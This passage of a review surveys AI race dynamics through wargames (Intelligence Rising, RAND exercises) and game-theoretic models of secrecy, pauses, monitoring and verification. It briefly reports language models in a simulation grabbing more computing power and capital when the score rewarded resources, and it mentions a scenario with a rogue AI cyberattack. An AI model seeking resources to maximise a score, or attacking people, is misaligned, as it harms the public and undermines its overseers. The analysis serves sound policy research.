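Theft of algorithmic secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, was among the most common events. Surprisingly often, one alliance led in research while the other led in cyber power, so the second could steal what the first had built. Victims frequently discovered only near the end that they had failed to secure their systems. Some companies and governments pooled their defences against an expected attack and still lost.

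Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply. Cheating was harder when players had put effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. Negotiations left until the last turns mostly failed. The facilitators thought cooperation had the best prospects when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification.

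Many games ended in a sudden crisis. In quite a few, the alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories, which slowed AI development without stopping it. Earlier agreements usually weakened when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, though how much depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

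No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the dangers. Some players agreed to pause before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The timing fits Tan's view that caution fades as deployment approaches.

### Imperfect reasoning, secrecy and history in play

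Avin and colleagues found that players facing many research options often chose at random or quickly settled on a "good enough" target, much like Simon's house seller, although no rule required them to reason badly. The researchers think this is partly an artefact of the game but may also reflect a real difficulty, especially if AI speeds up AI research. In almost all of the early structured games, players put as much as they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. In the later games, some government teams were still working on misinformation while companies were close to radically transformative AI.

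Asymmetric information comes from the rules, which allow secret actions, but players came up with their own uses for secrecy, such as publicly condemning others for things they were doing themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that a build-up of hard power could be less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, perhaps because rivals could see only the first. But secrecy wasn't necessary for a race, since the companies almost always raced even when all research was public.

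The technology tree is a state transition, since a team's research in one turn determines what it can attempt in the next. Trust also carried over between turns, and Avin and colleagues found that agreements were easier to reach if cooperation began early. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, most of the time players showed no awareness that policies chosen along the way would affect how anyone could govern the final technology. Early advantages did not always last, because a late theft could wipe out a lead that had taken several turns to build.

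### What the games can't show

The 43 games had no control group. Teams chose for themselves whether to keep research secret, so the games with open research may have differed from the others in many other ways. To find out what secrecy does, researchers would have to assign groups at random to versions with and without secret actions. Path dependence is even harder to test, because researchers would have to replay a game from the middle with one early event removed, and the original players would remember the first run.

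Some findings follow directly from the design. In most games, companies moved faster than governments could regulate them, but the designers had built the game to produce this outcome unless governments acted early. They also made technology advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly to keep the political setting familiar. By 2024, the pace had matched events better than they expected. That match gives some support to the lower levels of the technology tree, but none to the rules for the top levels, where even a well-kept agreement typically ended in a dice roll.

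A session's time limit may also contribute to broken treaties and last-minute attacks, because restraint is harder to sustain when few rounds remain, as in RAND's repeated game. A real race might have a similar deadline if the first superintelligence decided the outcome, but governments probably wouldn't know when it was coming.

The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI, which should make the moves more realistic. But participants tended to be young, educated and affluent, and of the 35 games that weren't fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI risk. The shortage of non-Western players is a particular problem for the findings about China. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about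 safety as the American one, and the facilitators say they themselves grew more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years. But they had mostly watched Westerners imagine how China would behave, and many of those players were more comfortable in Western roles.

For 26 of the games, the facilitators had no form to help them remember what happened, and they probably recalled nuclear wars more easily than dull compromises. They had also designed the game, judged which actions succeeded, compared notes between games and written the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and would like other teams to build their own games so that researchers can compare the results.

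The designers can reply that they aren't estimating probabilities. CSER describes the aim as creating futures that non-experts would be unlikely to imagine otherwise. In the early unstructured games, Avin and colleagues told players that about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening.

This argument supports the game well as a source of ideas. A single session is enough to show that a lagging alliance might steal the leader's model on the last turn, and a theorist can then add theft to an equation. The argument gives weaker support to claims about what "usually" happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recommend that governments explore extreme steps such as nationalisation early, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the dangers are.

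### Crisis exercises with officials

RAND has run shorter role-plays with people closer to power. Rich Girven of RAND wrote that its "Day After AGI" project had completed 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios by October 2025, and that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members.

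In a typical American exercise, 10 to 16 people act as the president's senior security advisers for two hours while a crisis unfolds over two turns. Dedicated notetakers record the discussion, so the findings depend less on memory than those from Intelligence Rising. But the players represent only the American government, and a script determines what China does. The exercises can therefore show how American officials might reason in a race, but not how two governments would respond to each other.

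*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. They disagreed largely about the values that would go into a payoff matrix, which suggests that a small table can describe the choice even when players are free to say anything.

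In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on four runs of the scenario, found that players wanted to confront China if it was the attacker but cooperate with it if a rogue AI was responsible, and that they considered the two responses mutually exclusive. A model in which the only unknown is a rival's capability would miss this problem, because the players didn't know who their opponent was.

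### Simulations played by software

Software can replay a race many times with one assumption changed, which human players can't do. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a prototype in which Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the company that made it. Each turn lasts a year, and the models choose their actions simultaneously. Panels of three models check the proposed actions and score the results. In dozens of three-year runs, the scoring formula heavily influenced behaviour. The models acquired more computing power and capital when the formula gave more weight to resources, and showed more restraint when it gave more weight to the judges' view of their conduct.

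This is a warning about designers' assumptions. The prototype also restricts the models to a fixed list of actions, a limitation that role-play was supposed to remove. There are seven, such as buying computing power or lobbying a government. None of these is a binding agreement, a theft or an attack, so most of the dramatic events in Intelligence Rising couldn't occur in the prototype.

Letting the models act freely creates a different problem. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a language model's text in an open-ended wargame can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin lists ways such games can fail, including opaque judging and a failure of strategic imagination, which would defeat the main purpose of playing. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame in which AI players represented two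 nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and say that the source of AI players' escalation is still unknown. For now, Matlin would use these games only to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions, and opposes using them to inform policy unless someone has made an auditable case that this is safe.

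## Does it matter whether rivals know each other's capabilities?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that a race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The paper uses a mathematical model, which can change what the teams know while holding everything else fixed. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising couldn't show the effect of secrecy on a race, because the teams decided for themselves what to hide.

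### A race in which the highest score wins

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

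Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$. Winning is then worth almost $s - \Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The follower gains by undercutting the leader if

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

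The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is greater than 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. With enmity $e = 1$, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The follower could win only by abandoning every precaution, and would then get nothing. With $e = 0.5$, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but it has no reason to try, because letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level even though neither team's capability changes.

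### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. A team can add at most 1 to its score by abandoning all safety, so capability matters much more than recklessness when $\mu$ is high.

In the no-information case, teams don't know any capabilities, including their own. Two teams in the same position choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $es$ more than a loss. But its risk also rises by $\varepsilon$ in the half of races it would have won anyway. The added risk exactly offsets the gain at $s = \mu/2e$. In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability, $x$, and chooses $s = x/(1+e)$, so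 weak teams take the most risk. Safety can't exceed 1 in either case.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its own position has little reason to take risks. With private information, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, since the winner must be weak too. With public information, a disaster is likely whenever the teams are close in capability, however strong they are. Close teams are more common than pairs of weak teams when capabilities vary widely. Doubling a large $\mu$ cuts the risk to a quarter with private information but only to about half with public information.

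Armstrong and colleagues point out the exception in the last row. If enmity is low and recklessness can easily make up for low capability, public information is safer than private information. The follower doesn't much mind losing, so a leader that knows it is ahead can be careful. In the two-team formulas, this happens at any enmity below 1 if $\mu$ is no greater than $e$.

Private information can also reverse the effect of competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the risk of doom rises when more firms share the same resources. By contrast, in the model discussed here, with private information, $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 6$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

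Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to the no-information case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now routinely measure what their models can do, which makes this harder to believe, so the useful comparison is between private and public information. The model also leaves out agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge secrecy can make harder to reach. Secrecy makes the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe harder to sustain, too.

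### When the better performer can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead let the higher score raise the probability of winning, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does. A state whose score is $d$ higher than its rival's wins with probability $1/(1+\exp(-md))$. Here $m$ is decisiveness, the reciprocal of the technological uncertainty $\sigma$ in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* If one of two equal states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent when $m = 5$ and to 88 percent when $m = 20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the contest becomes the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

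If the two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of $2/(me)$, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows what happens as the gap between them widens, when information is public and enmity is 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Capability gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 41% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 10% |
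| 20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 54% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 4% |

Disclosure therefore leads states to cut corners if they discover that their capabilities are close, but to compete less if they discover a wide gap. In this example, mainly the leader relaxes. The follower remains careless, but it rarely wins. If enmity were lower, the follower would be more careful too, because it would gain more from the leader's success.

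Higher decisiveness makes a close race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. But it makes the most unequal race in the table safer, because the careless follower is less likely to win by luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public with private information by averaging over all the capabilities the two states might have. With $\mu = 1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, they find that public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. They explain that states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful as luck matters more, while states that know only their own capability adjust slowly. They conclude that openness is best early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and secrecy is best in the final stages.

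The figure of 6 is open to doubt because the formula for private information appears to be wrong when luck plays a part. If $\mu$ is close to zero, all states have almost the same capability, so what they know makes almost no difference and the formulas should agree. But if enmity is 1, the formula for no information gives a safety level of $2/m$, while the one for private information gives about $1.39/m$.

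The error affects the comparison between private and public information. At a decisiveness of 5, the published formula gives a risk of about 40 percent with private information, slightly above the 39 percent with public information. But a strong state that followed the formula could do better by taking more care. If each state plays a true best reply, the risk with private information is about 31 percent. At a decisiveness of 3, the risks are about 13 percent with private information and 18 percent with public.

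For these values of $\mu$ and enmity, the danger disclosure creates between close rivals outweighs its benefit between distant ones, even when luck matters a good deal. The exception Armstrong and colleagues found, with lower enmity and a narrow range of capability, is a better argument for openness.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a race usually involves many tests along the way, each with some risk. In this version, the chance of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, and the loser's weight can be as high as one half.

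The more the loser's conduct matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. A state that takes more care then bears the whole loss of speed, but its rival gets part of the benefit. With equal weights on the winner's and loser's conduct and an enmity of 0.9, two equally capable states cut their safety by 45 percent. If decisiveness is 5, safety falls from 0.44 to 0.24. The loser also tends to be the weaker and less careful state, which adds to the danger. This setup is closer to Intelligence Rising, where several teams often deployed in the final turn, than to a model in which only the winner's AI can do harm.

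### Misjudged rivals

Players in these models may not know a rival's capability, but they always know the correct odds, whereas real governments have been badly wrong about them. Suppose the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is ahead by 1 but believes its lead is only 0.2. With an enmity of 1, it could have taken every precaution and still won. Because of its mistake, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80 percent.

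Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American atomic bomb project's preference for speed over safety during the Second World War partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged delay to allow more calculations. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Better information might not have been enough to make the project more cautious, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

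Underestimating a rival, by contrast, can make the race safer, even as it causes the leader to lose. Suppose the leader believes it is ahead by 1 but the true gap is 0.2, and the follower knows this. The leader takes every precaution, and the follower wins with a safety level just below 0.8. The risk of disaster is then about 20 percent, compared with 80 percent if the leader had known the truth.

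The United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave low priority to the speed of the American programme. He reversed that decision after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as their example of close rivals who race once they know each other's capabilities.

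Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as their example of distant rivals. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing its true capabilities.

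The researchers also cite South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking a race, and the many countries that accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because everyone knows how far behind they are. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to fit. The missile case also involves deception. Khrushchev wanted the United States to believe it was too far behind to compete, and the United States responded by building faster. It kept building even after it knew it was ahead, which is hard to explain by a lack of information.

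### What American and Chinese developers know

Many people underestimated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Hardly anyone had heard of it before early 2025, when it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, shook financial markets again in July 2026. Share prices show that investors were surprised, but American laboratories and intelligence agencies may have known more.

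Rivals can now test each other's released models, and many of the leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it was the best Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

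Other estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models differ. A Mozilla report puts it at four months (covered in Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*). Ahmed warned in November that it could reach nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, which measures the gap in performance rather than time, put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May (reported in ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October the figure was about 3 percent (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

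Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things on different dates, but it is large enough to affect behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, which means complete safety. If capability grows steadily, a leader that believes it is four months ahead will take half the precautions of one that believes it is eight months ahead, unless eight months is more than enough for complete safety.

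All these comparisons also miss models that a company has built but not released. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model when it announced in April 2026 that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Chinese laboratories can test the best American model on sale, and American developers can examine China's open models closely, but each side has to guess how much better the other's unreleased models are. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues analyse a race in which one side knows more about its rival than the other does.

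Even with an exact measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models, American companies might still lack the information they need to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish capabilities that Chinese developers produce themselves from those they derive from the United States, for example by training on the outputs of American models. The measured gap reflects both. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less new American work to draw on, so their recent rate of catching up may be a poor guide to how fast they would close the gap.

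### Warnings that reveal progress

A laboratory can choose what to disclose, but warning others of a danger may require it to reveal some of its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others prepare defences, for example by patching vulnerable software. It also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is well advanced, because advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often.

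In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. The rival gains by accelerating only if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, the rival would therefore accelerate after each warning. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose if the rival accelerates. In one version, 18 percent of them publish, compared with 28 percent of the others. This lowers advanced laboratories' share of warnings to exactly the 60 percent threshold, and the rival accelerates after 61 percent of warnings.

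Paying laboratories to publish warnings can increase the risk of an accident. A moderate subsidy produces more warnings and reduces the risk, but a larger one leads the rival to accelerate after every warning, which makes the overall risk higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk when there is no subsidy and the laboratory's only motive is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. Such a laboratory would accept the cost of a warning only if the benefit of better defences outweighed the danger from a faster rival.

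In Ding's example, a confidential channel to defenders reduces accident risk more than six times as much as a larger subsidy does, even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders. Some advanced laboratories use the channel instead of issuing a public warning, and the rival then accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings.

The model assumes that a warning contains no direct information about capability. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos included benchmark results, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the danger alone. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity, but Ding says we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The benefit of a confidential channel also depends on rivals not learning about the reports, which may be hard to ensure because even a rumour can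 prompt a response. According to Ding, OpenAI said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

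## Does it matter whether a pause can be seen and a rival trusted?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is hard when both sides say they want it.

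### Stopping in full view

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, as in the pacing model. Unlike in that model, the danger comes from developing new technology rather than using existing technology, so it depends only on the leader's progress and ends once both firms have stopped.

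A firm that continues a little longer raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. With the same profit formula as in the pacing model, a firm whose rival has stopped continues until the hazard rate reaches $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and the hazard rate starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 0.5 after about 4 units of time. If both firms are still active then and one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because continuing alone would no longer raise its expected profits. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and it gains by doing so. A firm that stopped earlier would only give its rival a lead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with these profits, both firms stop exactly when the hazard rate reaches $\alpha$ in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

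Instant observation limits the race, but the ceiling is still too high because each firm ignores the damage that its progress does to its rival's profits. If the two could choose a stopping time together, they would stop when the hazard reached $\alpha - \beta$, which is 0.25 in this example, after 2.3 units of time. The chance of a disaster by then is 31 percent, compared with 63 percent at the ceiling.

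The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version in which finished systems stay dangerous, which may suit models with downloadable weights, since nobody can withdraw them. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, so a little more progress is worthwhile as long as

$$\alpha > \frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the hazard, $\lambda'$ is the speed at which it is rising and $r$ is the discount rate. If $\lambda'$ and $r$ are both 0.1 and $\alpha$ is still 0.5, a small advance loses money when the hazard is 0.05 but pays when it is 0.3. Firms already in great danger have little future left to protect.

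### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are as before, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is constant at 1, so each firm would rather stop if its rival does. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.18. The table gives the payoffs when one firm stops first and the other keeps racing until it finds out.

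| Average delay | Stop first | Stop second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

At an average delay of 20, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. If each firm expects the other to race until it sees a stop, neither stops, and a disaster is certain. This outcome is an equilibrium whenever the average delay is longer than

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha},$$

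which is 15 in the example. That is a very lenient requirement. At a hazard of 1, a race lasts 1 unit of time on average before a disaster ends it, so news that takes 15 units on average has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. A firm will take that chance because a safe future is worth so much more to it than a race. When firms are patient and the danger is high, slow news on its own is therefore a weak explanation for racing.

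When news is fast, each firm is instead tempted to stop second, because it can keep advancing while its rival stands still. Both may race past the ceiling, each hoping the other will stop first, which game theorists call a war of attrition. But with an average delay of 0.1, the firm that stops second gains only 0.63 more than the one that stops first, and every moment of joint racing puts a payoff of nearly 10 at risk, so neither keeps racing for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the delay.

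### When a rival might never stop

In the examples so far, each firm is certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The mathematics requires only that this type never stops, so it could also describe a government that thinks the warnings are nonsense or considers second place as bad as extinction. Watching a rival race doesn't reveal its type, because a rational firm also races while it waits for someone else to stop.

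In the same example, suppose each firm thinks its rival is only 8.3 percent likely to be rational. The two might agree to stop at the same moment, but either could then break the agreement and keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped. Without an agreement, one firm could stop first and hope that the other would follow. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| Average delay | Stop together as agreed | Race on until proof arrives | Stop first, without an agreement | Both race forever |
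|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.7 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a delay of 3.3, the agreement holds because proof would take too long to be worth waiting for. At 1.7, proof would come soon enough that each firm prefers to wait for it, so neither stops and the proof never comes. The two race until a disaster, even if both are rational and each would have stopped alongside a rival it trusted. At 0.5, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, because a rational rival would soon notice and follow. By Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds, as monitoring improves, early stopping disappears at an average delay of about 2.3 and returns at about 0.56.

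They divide trust into three zones, whose boundaries depend on the delay:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- With high trust, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability is at most $(\bar\ell/\ell)^2$. Here $\ell$ is the odds that a rival is rational, and $\bar\ell$ is the odds at which stopping first begins to pay.

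If monitoring keeps improving, the middle zone eventually disappears and a single boundary separates low trust from high.

Just inside the high-trust zone, that limit is still high. With a delay of 0.5, $\bar\ell$ is 0.086, and a firm that considers its rival 8.3 percent likely to be rational puts the odds at 0.09. The probability that two rational firms race forever could then be as high as 90 percent, or 30 percent with instant news. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the limit at a delay of 0.5 falls below 1 percent. In this example, more trust can lower the limit far more than greater transparency can.

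How much trust a firm needs before it stops first depends on its discount rate and the hazard. In the example, a firm with instant news would stop first if it thought its rival just 5 percent likely to be rational. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, that threshold is 35 percent. A higher discount rate and a lower hazard reduce what the firm gains from a safe future, so it needs more confidence in its rival before it takes the risk.

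Monitoring does harm in this model partly because stopping is permanent. A firm that stops when its rival never will loses its place for good, and it can avoid that loss by waiting for proof that the rival is willing to stop. If firms could restart, as in the pacing model, faster news would instead reduce what a firm loses by stopping first to test its rival's response. Fudenberg and Koh haven't yet solved this case. They expect that threats to resume could support stopping earlier than the ceiling, but could also keep a race going beyond it.

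### How much inspection a pause needs

After both sides have stopped, each has to worry that the other will secretly restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. In its worked example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors find out in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the open race.

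Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches 32 percent, because $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2$ is about 2.5. Inspection need not be intensive to reach that level. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, and inspectors who took 31 months on average to find a violation would have a 32 percent chance of finding it within those 12 months.

Monitoring gets harder during the pause because both countries keep acquiring computing power. A follower that began cheating one year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed. Inspections therefore have to become more intense. In Gan's example, their cost exceeds the gains from cooperation once the pause passes 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months,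 while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These time limits depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. They also assume that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would fall behind but still reach the final milestone first.

Gan's 32 percent chance of detection is enough only against a rival that responds to incentives. If a country cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent, inspectors would have to find violations six times as fast, which would cost about three and a half times as much as either country would be willing to pay. Verification is therefore much more expensive when a rival's motives are in doubt, because inspectors have to catch nearly all violations instead of just enough to deter cheating.

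Monitoring could also restore a leader's caution in Tan's model, but only by confirming that the rival is a long way from deploying.

### Progress that stays hidden until release

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and nobody doubts anyone's rationality. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, it earns nothing and poses no danger, and the rival can't see it. A firm that has been pacing itself can therefore switch to full speed in secret. The rival speeds up too when the first of the resulting models appears, but by then the firm that switched first has a lead that the rival can't close while both race.

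Take the profit figures used earlier for the pacing model ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$, $g = 1/2$), with a constant hazard $\lambda$ above the safety threshold. Per unit of profit when the first hidden model comes out, cheating with a lag of $L$ is worth

$$B(L) = \frac{1}{1.5+\lambda} - \left(\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-\frac{1}{2+\lambda}\right)e^{-(1.5+\lambda)L}.$$

With no lag, $B(L)$ is $1/(2+\lambda)$, the value of an open race between level firms. As the lag grows, it approaches $1/(1.5+\lambda)$, the value of racing against a rival that never reacts. Pacing is worth 0.4, so it holds if $B(L)$ is at most 0.4.

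| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheats builds a lead of 0.3 before its rival reacts, which makes its profits 36 percent higher than if the rival had kept level. The fear of a disaster just outweighs this gain. If the hazard falls by a third, to 0.6, the tolerable lag falls by about six-sevenths. A pacing agreement therefore needs much better visibility when firms see only moderate danger.

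These lags don't convert sensibly into months. If a firm discounted its profits at 30 percent a year, one unit of time would be ten years, and a lag of 0.09 would be nearly eleven months. But profits in an all-out race would then grow by only about 10 percent a year, far too slow for today's AI companies.

Real lags can be long compared with companies' leads. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He also described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company that judged its rivals only by their releases could therefore miss a change as large as a typical lead.

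Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who track research inside the company. They name METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, as a candidate. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes that the law require them. Their proposed job is to check a company's safety practices. To shorten the lag, they would also have to let rivals know how fast the company was advancing, which companies may resist much more strongly.

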